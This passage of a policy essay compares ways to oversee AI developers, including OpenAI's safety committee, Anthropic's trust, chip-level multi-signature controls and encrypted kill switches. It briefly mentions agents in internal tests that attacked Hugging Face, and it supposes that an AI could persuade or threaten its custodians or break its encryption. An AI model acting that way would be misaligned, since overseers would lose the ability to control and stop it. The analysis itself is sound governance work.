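Unlike most such bodies, the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for data had also held up releases on many other occasions. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, also reported that the committee had formally delayed models. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers take the committee seriously, but weaker evidence of what would happen if they badly wanted a release. Kolter didn't identify the models in his testimony or explain why they were delayed.

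The veto applies most clearly to releases. By that point, OpenAI has already trained the model, and its staff may have been using it for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them. The agreement also covers the safety of "model development", so the committee could claim a say over training, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

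### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors balance profit against the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, to choose some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would start by appointing one of five directors and eventually appoint three.

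The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 kept that majority in place but gave the founders control of nearly everything else that shareholders decide. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 percent, however many shares they own. The general vote elects the other three directors.

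Unless most of the founders agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's special share has no expiry date.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The criticism is partly fair if trustees are expected to judge models themselves, but their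 main job is to pick directors, and broad experience may be more useful for that.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. This protects them from the chief executive better than any arrangement at OpenAI, but a trustee who often disagrees with the others needs their votes every year to stay. The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee in advance about new appointments. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee. She therefore learns of new trustees in advance but cannot veto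 them.

A single resignation can end the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. In April 2026 Anthropic announced, in a statement quoted by Kingston, that a new appointment had given the directors chosen by the trust a majority. One of those four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, who is also a director, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). For at least four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three, though the trust could have restored its majority by appointing a replacement.

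Outsiders also disagree about who can overrule the trust. The early essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently change or abolish it on terms the company had not published. In June 2026 Gioino reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. But loops found no such rule in the charter and assumed it was in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and the employees, who hold a class of shares that votes on a few protected matters, could together overrule the trust.

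Fried considers a power to remove the trust an advantage, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid the kind of fight that destroyed the boards at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and so will keep some influence. This is plausible for disputes about money, but less reassuring if the danger comes from the company's leaders, because the founders would then help decide whether the trust survived. The founders would still need the support of Anthropic's employees, who might back them, as OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023, or might refuse.

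### Whether appointing directors amounts to a veto

Anthropic's trust appoints directors but cannot itself refuse a change to a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Under the prospectus, the trust's share generally carries no vote except to elect and remove the directors it appoints. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had described the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's published policy gives the trust direct approval only over risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

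The trust's directors also do not automatically decide on releases. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to Anthropic's board. The board has a safety and risk committee, and its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills. Reporting on the prospectus does not mention the committee having a veto like that of OpenAI's committee.

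If Anthropic's chief executive wanted the retraining in the running example, the trust might not hear of it in advance. The trust is entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would help against a manoeuvre like Unilever's, but there is no public evidence that ordinary retraining is one of them. If the trustees did hear of the plan and objected, they would have to persuade their directors to stop it or replace them with others who would, and the company could deploy the new weights before the trustees had met.

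Each of these steps can fail. Suppose the trustees hear of 80 percent of harmful changes in time, object to 80 percent of those, and get the directors to act on 80 percent of their objections. They would stop 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of harmful changes. If the servers required a council's signature, a council with the same judgement would stop 80 percent, because no change could go ahead without its signature, including a change it had not been told about. The percentages are invented, but the difference arises for any figures below 100.

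Defenders of the trust can reply that a board majority is worth more than a veto over single changes. The board supervises the chief executive, so managers have a reason to avoid plans that its majority would reject, and an observer would see no refusals. Four directors can also change how the company makes decisions, which a custodial council cannot do. If they voted for a rule that no new specification or major retraining could proceed without the safety committee's consent, Anthropic would have such a veto. Gioino reported before the listing that some board decisions needed a supermajority, so four votes may not always be enough.

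The objection is therefore right about the present arrangement. The trust can influence who runs Anthropic over several years, and could probably get a veto created, but it cannot be relied on to stop a change planned for next week. Frazier called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The arrangement also depends on the character of the four directors they choose, because those directors would have to refuse the change.

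### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has refused the company far more often than any AI council has. It began hearing cases in 2020, and its rulings on particular posts are binding. Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back. The trustees can remove members for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for their content decisions. OpenAI's agreement with California gives its safety committee neither the secure funding nor the limit on removals, but a custodial council could copy both.

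The Oversight Board has much less authority over Meta's general rules. It can recommend changes, and Meta must respond but doesn't have to adopt them. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook decided on a two-year suspension.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than all the Oversight Board's rulings combined. The board later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure, but had no power to block them. An AI council that could rule on a model's individual answers but had no power over its specification would be in the same position.

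The board has also had trouble getting information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. The board learned how large the system was from leaked documents published by the Wall Street Journal. A council at an AI company would depend even more on what the company chose to tell it, because users can see public posts and appeal to the board about them, while hardly anyone outside an AI company can see a training run.

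### Evaluators who can look and publish

Late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access to this work. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that supervisors station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has a set scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask to delay publication.

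These evaluators may learn things that part-time directors would miss, and they can tell the public, but they cannot stop a training run or a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison with bank examiners leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can also escalate a concern through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and the right to publish is closer to an auditor, whose findings may arrive after the training run has ended.

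An oversight body also needs the will to use its powers, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. The Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Public warnings can work even without formal power, since a company may delay a release to avoid a damaging report. This works only if the report comes out in time and customers or officials care about it.

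OpenAI now has a committee that can veto a release, but the committee has no known staff. The company also has assessors with access but no veto. If the assessors could report to the committee without going through managers, the committee could refuse a model based on evidence that was not prepared by the people who wanted to release it. The company would still choose the assessors and could end their contracts, so the foundation would do better to hire them itself.

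### A named person, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for whether anyone at a company can actually say no. The company must name a person with defined authority, because naming only a committee or a job title leaves no individual responsible. It must also give the date the arrangement took effect and a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, someone must have used the power to stop the system or tested that power under independent observation. If neither has happened, the company must say so.

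| Body | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Zico Kolter, as chair | October 2025, for the present terms | Two formal requests for delay | Used, without known resistance |
| Anthropic's trust | Four trustees, none solely responsible | Board majority from April 2026, interrupted in May | None published | No known use |
| Evaluators inside the two companies | Organisations named | October and November 2026 | Six METR staff at Anthropic | No power to stop |
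| Meta's Oversight Board | Members named | 2020 | Published rulings | Used often, on posts only |

OpenAI's committee comes closest to passing the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. Whether the committee is an exception depends on whether the foundation counts as part of the company, since Kolter is outside the corporation that builds the models but inside the foundation that owns part of it. The committee's number also became public through trial testimony, whereas a company that wanted to pass the test would have published it.

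Counting refusals can mislead, because a committee that never refuses may be inattentive or may oversee careful managers who fix problems before asking for approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge, which would include the times when Kolter's committee asked for more data and a release was delayed. This test can show that a power exists and that people know how to use it, but not whether they challenged the right models.

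The test also favours powers that people use often, whereas the trust's most important powers are ones everyone hopes it will never need. Anthropic could address this with a drill, which the test allows. Without warning its engineers, the company could notify the trustees of a harmless retraining and ask them to stop it while METR's staff watched. The drill would show whether the notice reached all the trustees, how long they took to agree, whether the directors acted, and whether the servers kept running the old weights. If the new model was already answering users by then, Anthropic would know that its trust needs a veto or a key.

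## Proposals to divide control of AI among companies or states

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust each oversee one company, and neither holds a key. Several proposals would give rival companies or foreign governments a say over an AI system, often enforced by cryptography or by the chips it runs on. A rival is a more independent key holder than a safety officer, whose job depends on the developer's chief executive. But a rival may also refuse a good change because the delay helps its own business or army.

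### Rivals that control part of each other's systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, called the basic idea "shareable execution control". They imagine two laboratories, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology, and Beta does the same for Alpha, so each has less reason to race the other.

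In the simplest version, a program runs only after people from both institutes have entered passwords. A more general method is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own data secret. Hackers might defeat a purely cryptographic lock, so Critch and Krueger also consider physically separating the parts of a trained model and giving some to each institute. They cite a method Martic and colleagues proposed in 2018. An institute could try to retrain the parts it lacks, so the separation protects best when training is very expensive.

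A password does not identify which version of a model it starts, so Alpha could retrain its system after Beta approved it. Beta's approval would have to apply to a particular fingerprint of the weights.

The institutes also have to decide who can stop a system. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might shut down only if every overseer agrees, while others might shut down if any one overseer orders it. If the institutes often disagree about whether a system is working properly, they may stop it so often that it becomes useless and neither wants to keep sharing it. Once a society depends on an AI system, anyone who can switch it off can use that power for blackmail. Critch and Krueger would therefore give the power only to secure and trustworthy institutions and revoke it if they appeared to abuse it. But whoever can revoke that power has the final say, so the two institutes would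 need a third party to make that decision.

### Training runs that need several signatures

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* would apply the second key earlier, to the chips that train a model. The developer would submit a planned training run, and the chips would start only once every party had signed it. The signers could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares the scheme to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons and considers it justified only in extreme circumstances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes the same control in a proposed Secure Chips Agreement between states. The member states would produce all the latest AI chips, so they could require manufacturers to build in this control.

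Anyone with a veto over large training runs could block useful advances as well as dangerous ones, so a scheme meant to spread power would give each signer a great deal of it. The signers also need to know enough about a run to judge it, but its details may be trade secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that a run stays within a size limit.

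A signature requirement based on the size of a training run could miss the change in the running example, in which a chief executive wants a model to give the company's instructions more weight. Retraining a finished model usually takes far less computing than training it did. If chips require signatures for runs above 10²⁶ operations and the retraining takes 10²⁴, it would start without anyone's consent. Lowering the limit a hundredfold would catch it, but signers would also have to review many harmless experiments. Requiring signatures for training runs is therefore better suited to controlling who builds a more capable model than to controlling whom an existing model serves.

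### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A rule that chips must wait for signatures is effective only if the hardware enforcing it is secure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware devices called flexHEGs, which could enforce such rules even against the government that owns the chips.

Each AI chip, or a small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could measure the work, sign statements about it and, if its owners or governments wanted, block work that broke a rule. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wiped the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip. The design would be open source so that rival states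 could check it for back doors.

Applying a limit to a large training run means counting operations across thousands of chips, and a single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip whose work has reached it and send the list along with the data. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

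A developer might also split a forbidden run into several permitted ones by saving the half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. The processors could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had inspected it or had seen its fingerprint at least three months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, training a model that needed 10²⁷ would then take ten runs and more than two years.

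The guarantee processor can measure a computation but not its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips searching for flaws in a computer system, where the same computation could serve an owner who means to repair the flaws or one who means to exploit them. Training a model to favour the company likewise looks much like training it to be more helpful to users. A rule could require the chips to run an approved test on the finished weights before releasing them, but people would still have to design a test that detected the new loyalty.

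### A quorum that can change the quorum

The rules on these chips would need updating, and whoever can update the rules controls the chips. Each guarantee processor would therefore hold a list of approvers and install an update only after a quorum had signed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a number within an agreed range might require fewer signatures.

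To stop owners from avoiding a new rule by declining to install it, each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without current rules would lock. In *flexHEG* (2025), David Dalrymple, who originated the design, suggested updating the rules every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. Quarterly updates would suit approvers who meet in person, like the officers who guard the internet's root key, but signing every ten minutes would need computers that are always online, like the validators that thieves took over at Ronin.

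Dalrymple also wants "a quorum to change the quorum". Chips might first accept rules signed by one government, then require signatures from two of three allied governments, and later from five of seven, without anyone replacing the hardware. But if any five of the seven can change the list of approvers, they can also remove the other two or reduce the quorum to one. Such changes should therefore need more signatures than ordinary rules, even though this makes it harder to replace an approver who has lost a key.

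Another safeguard is an update that permanently limits what later updates can do. Approvers could use it to promise never to block a certain kind of computation. This protects the chips' owners by restricting the people who make the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simple version called a ratchet, in which the rules can only become more permissive. The rules would have to start out very strict, because nobody could tighten them after discovering a new danger.

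More selective promises are harder to write. For example, no one has a precise technical definition of a rule that unfairly disadvantages one country. A permanent promise may also preserve a mistake. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the protected minimum contains a security flaw, nobody can repair it without the users' cooperation.

Large states would probably insist on a veto over the rules. If seven of ten votes could pass a rule, a state would need four votes to block it alone. The others might outvote a state with fewer and slow down the chips it relies on most. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests having a few approvers, all of whom must sign any new rule. New restrictions would then need the agreement of the approver most willing to take risks.

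A majority could extend the current rules to stop a disagreement from locking every chip. Some states could then cheat by publicly signing a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for their own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a state could hide some chips and claim they had been lost in transit.

### Binding chips or checking on each other

The same paper expresses doubt that major powers should accept binding restrictions on their chips at all. One of them might secretly learn to bypass the guarantee processor and then refuse to sign any more changes, leaving it the only state free of the rules. Chips could instead prove what they have done without blocking anything, and each state could respond to a violation by leaving the agreement. Because no state would need another's consent, this is mutual inspection rather than two-key control.

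The paper uses a simple model to ask when two rival states would keep such an agreement. Let the value of keeping it be 1, and let *g* be the value of winning a race to dominate AI. Let *d* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat would win a race that avoided one. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating pays if

*g*(1 − *d*)*w* > 1.

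If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has a better than 74 percent chance of winning. According to the paper, inspection could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the chance below that. But if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56 percent chance is enough, which a small head start might provide. The model also assumes that the agreement removes the major risks of AI, which inspection alone may not do.

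### Intelsat for AGI

Several countries could build the most advanced AI together instead of restraining their rivals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.

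The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four are important in making chips. China and other countries could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations, and the project would hire one or more companies to do its own development.

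| Act | Who must agree | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | A majority of votes; the United States has 52 percent | Treaty |
| Limits on the specification, deployment, release of weights | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | Treaty |
| Decrypting the weights | Two thirds of founders | Divided key |
| Shutting down the data centres | Leaders of every founder would have access to the switches | The switches |

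The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps by Shamir's secret sharing. Six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States would need five partners, but any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without it. If the United States objected, the project could split the key into an American part and an allied part, and divide only the allied part among the other founders. The United States would then have a veto but still could not act alone.

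The founders might also fail together. If the five countries that share intelligence all believed the same false report, they would need only one more founder to decrypt the weights.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent, for a total of 67 percent, barely above the two thirds needed to change the specification. Without votes from outside the founding group, the United States would therefore need nearly all its partners. The plan also requires a separate majority of founders, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the treaty, if the project counted only the founders' shares before other countries had bought any, the United States would hold 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and could change the specification alone. This difference is important because the treaty gives preventing an AI loyal to one country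 or one person as an example of what the specification's limits should do.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States. The shared switches are there in case the American government seizes the data centres once the project has built AGI. In a footnote, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the allies owned the half outside the United States, they could halve the project's computing power but not stop the American half.

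The United States has accepted limits of this kind on an important technology before, in the satellite organisation Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the 1964 agreement, which gave the country 60.1 percent of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points, so Washington had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days without agreement, some decisions needed only 8.5 more points, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A later agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent.

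Intelsat is good evidence that weighted voting can work when the leading country wants partners. It is weaker evidence for shared keys, because its members had votes but no technical means of stopping the system. The United States also joined partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and losing an argument about satellites would have harmed it less than losing one about AGI.

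Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that its own approach, in which governments set rules for a project open to international investors, would be more practical if AGI arrives soon.

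*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or refuse new training runs in a project run by the United States alone. Such a board needs no new cryptography, but a later Congress could abolish it, which it could not do to key shares held by other countries.

### After the founders unlock the weights

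If six founders agree to decrypt a model for the project to use, the servers then hold a readable copy, so the founders cannot lock that version again. Since half the servers would be in the United States, a readable copy would probably be in the country that the encryption is meant to restrain.

Protected hardware can reduce this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a secure enclave, an area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) reports a small demonstration with the company Mithril Security. An "AI custodian" leased a model to a borrower, who ran it on their own computers. The enclave kept the weights hidden from the borrower, reported usage to the custodian, and let the custodian switch the model off. The demonstration used ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for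 AI, and its makers said it was not ready for use because it still lacked defenses against some attacks on the hardware.

A flexHEG network would extend this to large models. The guarantee processor would encrypt weights before they left one device, so only other approved devices could decrypt them. The rules could let a country query the model but not retrain it, which would protect against one country changing the model on its own, even after the founders had unlocked it.

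The founders would have to choose whether anyone could withdraw that access. The custodian in the demonstration had an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. Dalrymple describes the opposite arrangement, in which a country runs a shared model on its own hardware and the supplier can never take it back. An off-switch lets the allies stop an American government that breaks the treaty, but a copy of a model that has one cannot also guarantee the allies permanent access if an American government wants to cut them off.

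The host of a data centre can also take its time attacking the hardware. Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that show signs of tampering from those that disable the chip when tampered with. The first kind is enough for an agreement based on inspection, because the other states learn of the violation and can respond. Only the second kind would help against a government willing to seize a model openly, because detection would not deter it.

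### An AI that runs while encrypted

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an online forum post, proposes avoiding readable copies altogether by running the model under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose the owner of two numbers, 5 and 3, hides them by adding 20 to the first and 30 to the second. A computer given only 25 and 33 adds them and returns 58. The owner subtracts 50 and gets the right answer, 8, without revealing either number to the computer. Fully homomorphic encryption hides data much more securely and also allows multiplication, so in principle an entire AI model could run on encrypted data.

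The proposal divides the key among *n* custodians, *m* of whom must take part whenever someone sends the model a question or reads its answer. The custodians monitor these inputs and outputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides the inner workings of the program that combines their shares, so nobody sees the whole key. If the custodians notice dangerous behaviour, they destroy enough shares to leave fewer than *m*, and the model can no longer interpret inputs from the outside world or affect anything in it.

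With a quorum of three out of five, custodians would have to destroy three shares to stop the model. With three out of seven they would have to destroy five, so a low quorum makes the model easier to use but harder to stop. Destroying shares is permanent, so a false alarm would leave the developer without its model. Custodians could first refuse to take part while they investigated, and destroy their shares only if somebody was about to seize them.

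The proposal lists as a limitation that the encrypted AI would need so much computing power that it could not compete with an ordinary one. Early forms of homomorphic encryption could turn a single bit of data into thousands or even millions of bits. In a similar proposal, Hedderich starts by "assuming god like computational budgets". The custodians' time is another obstacle. If a million questions and answers arrived each day and each pair took one minute to read, every custodian would need more than 2,000 full-time readers. Software would have to do most of the reading, and whoever controlled that software would influence every custodian.

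One commenter objected that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would do nearly the same job, and that the switch was not the weak part anyway, because the AI could persuade people that it was harmless, threaten them, or exploit a flaw in the hardware. The proposal's author replied that a thief who broke into the server room could not use the weights without the key, and that nobody would know which custodians to threaten. But the author agreed that people were the weakest part and called the scheme a marginal improvement.

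The reply about theft is right, and it is the scheme's main advantage over the divided weights in Forethought's plan. Anonymity is a more doubtful benefit, because outsiders who don't know who the custodians are can't tell whether one person controls several of them. OpenZeppelin wanted to limit pseudonymous members on Arbitrum's council for this reason.

The AI might also break the encryption. The proposal would keep the AI below the level of intelligence needed for that, but acknowledges that this level is hard to know. An earlier proposal, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, depends on the same kind of mathematics. It replaces the custodians with an automatic test that would release only an AI it could certify as friendly, but nobody has such a test.

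### Keeping the old model

A developer that deletes a model after replacing it destroys the best evidence of what it changed, and could not restore the old behaviour if a council or a court ordered it to. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, but outsiders cannot check whether the files still exist.

One remedy is to leave a copy of the model with an outside custodian, who would return it on agreed conditions. Storing a model of several terabytes would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars a year. However, thieves would have a second place to steal it from, a risk cryptographers warned about with stored keys in the Clipper debate. To reduce this risk, the custodian could hold an encrypted copy while the developer and a council each kept part of the key.

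A proof of retention avoids the need for a second copy. The developer registers a fingerprint of the weights, adds some redundant data so that small losses can be repaired, and divides the file into blocks. Periodically, a checker picks blocks at random. The developer must return a short answer that it can calculate only if it still has those blocks, and that reveals nothing about their contents. If the developer had deleted 1 percent of the file, a check of 460 random blocks would miss the loss only about 1 percent of the time, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is 0.0098. Anyone could follow the public record of these checks.

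The proof shows that the developer still has the file it registered, but that file might not be the real model. A developer could register a file of zeros and prove every month that it still had it. An auditor would have to compare the fingerprint with the weights on the servers while the model was in use. After that, a different fingerprint on the servers would show that the model had been replaced.

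In the running example, neither method would stop the chief executive from deploying a retrained model. But an investigator with access to the preserved version could put the same questions to both models and measure how far the new one favoured the company. Investigators might also discover years later that an old model had a hidden loyalty, if methods of finding them improve. The developer would have to give investigators the right to run it, because proving that a model has been kept doesn't give anyone access to it.

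### How much of this exists

| Part | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dividing keys; accepting updates only with several signatures | In use outside AI |
| Enclaves that hide data from a computer's owner | On sale, including on AI chips |
| A leased model with hidden weights and an outside off-switch | Demonstrated in 2023 on ordinary processors |
| Proofs that someone still has a file | Methods exist; AI developers have yet to adopt them |
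| Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Described |
| Guarantee processors in enclosures that resist a state | Described, though some components exist |
| Weights divided among countries, with shared switches | Described |
| A leading AI model that runs while encrypted | Described; far too expensive |

The proposals for states depend most on hardware that does not yet exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and concluded that those most needed to verify a treaty were also the least mature. Counting operations on the chip itself was technically plausible, but no working prototypes existed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use.

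Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. Yet they estimated that, once manufacturers began work, chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work. Even if manufacturers had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, that would happen between late 2028 and 2033. Adding parts to existing chips or changing their built-in software would be faster but easier to defeat. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a major outside research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres it would protect.

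Buyers would also have to ask for these features early. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that manufacturers must include them before they send a chip's final design to the factory. Meanwhile, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). A chief executive who was blocked from retraining a model on the new chips could do it on the old ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments find existing stockpiles now and steer small buyers towards renting computing power, because chips scattered among many owners are hard to track.

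## Capture, deadlock and emergency powers

Tamper-resistant chips would make a council harder to evade, but they would not stop its members from siding with the developer, failing to agree, or taking a week to approve an urgent repair.

### Capture

Economists say that a supervisor has been captured when it serves the people it is supposed to watch. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains how this happens among three parties: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. For an AI oversight council, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the council is the supervisor.

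In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. The principal sees only the engineer's report. If the principal knows about every payment among the three, a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report, because it gives the engineer no reason to lie. The principal can then pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, every hidden fault saves the worker money that the two can share. The engineer then reports no faults, and the principal gains nothing from hiring an engineer. A council captured in this way could be worse than no council, because its signature would reassure the public.

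The reward for a false report is usually a favour, since cash would be evidence of a bribe. Tirole notes that defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with and can always say they hired them for their talent. An AI developer could likewise offer council members research grants or a job after their term. Suppose the job is worth $1 million to a member, and a false report has a 20 percent chance of discovery. Only a penalty above $5 million would deter the member. Few people could pay that, so it is more practical to ban members from working for the developer for some years after their term, although fewer experts will then agree to serve.

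Secret bargains also need trust, because no court will enforce them. People who work together for years can rely on each other to return a favour, so Tirole expects organisations to keep such relationships short. The French corps of senior civil servants move their members between posts while keeping their jobs and pay secure. A council could do the same by giving members long terms but regularly changing which of them deals with the training team, though each newcomer would need time to learn the work.

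Staggered terms slow capture through appointments. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a chief executive who controls every appointment still needs three years to fill a majority of the seats. This works only if the chief executive can't dismiss members early. Members of the US Federal Trade Commission serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Donald Trump removed two anyway in March 2025. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the legal protection was unconstitutional, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). The president can now dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies at will, and could probably do the same to members of an AI council set up as a federal agency.

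Separate appointing bodies are a stronger protection, because someone who captures one of them gains only its seats. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show mathematically that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can guard against capture. American banking provides some evidence, because certain banks rotate between federal and state supervisors on a fixed schedule, and researchers can compare how both treat the same bank under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found more bank failures in the states with more lenient supervisors, and attributed part of the leniency to capture by local industry. But state supervisors reversed some of the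 federal downgrades, and the inconsistency delayed corrections. A council with several appointers should expect similar disputes.

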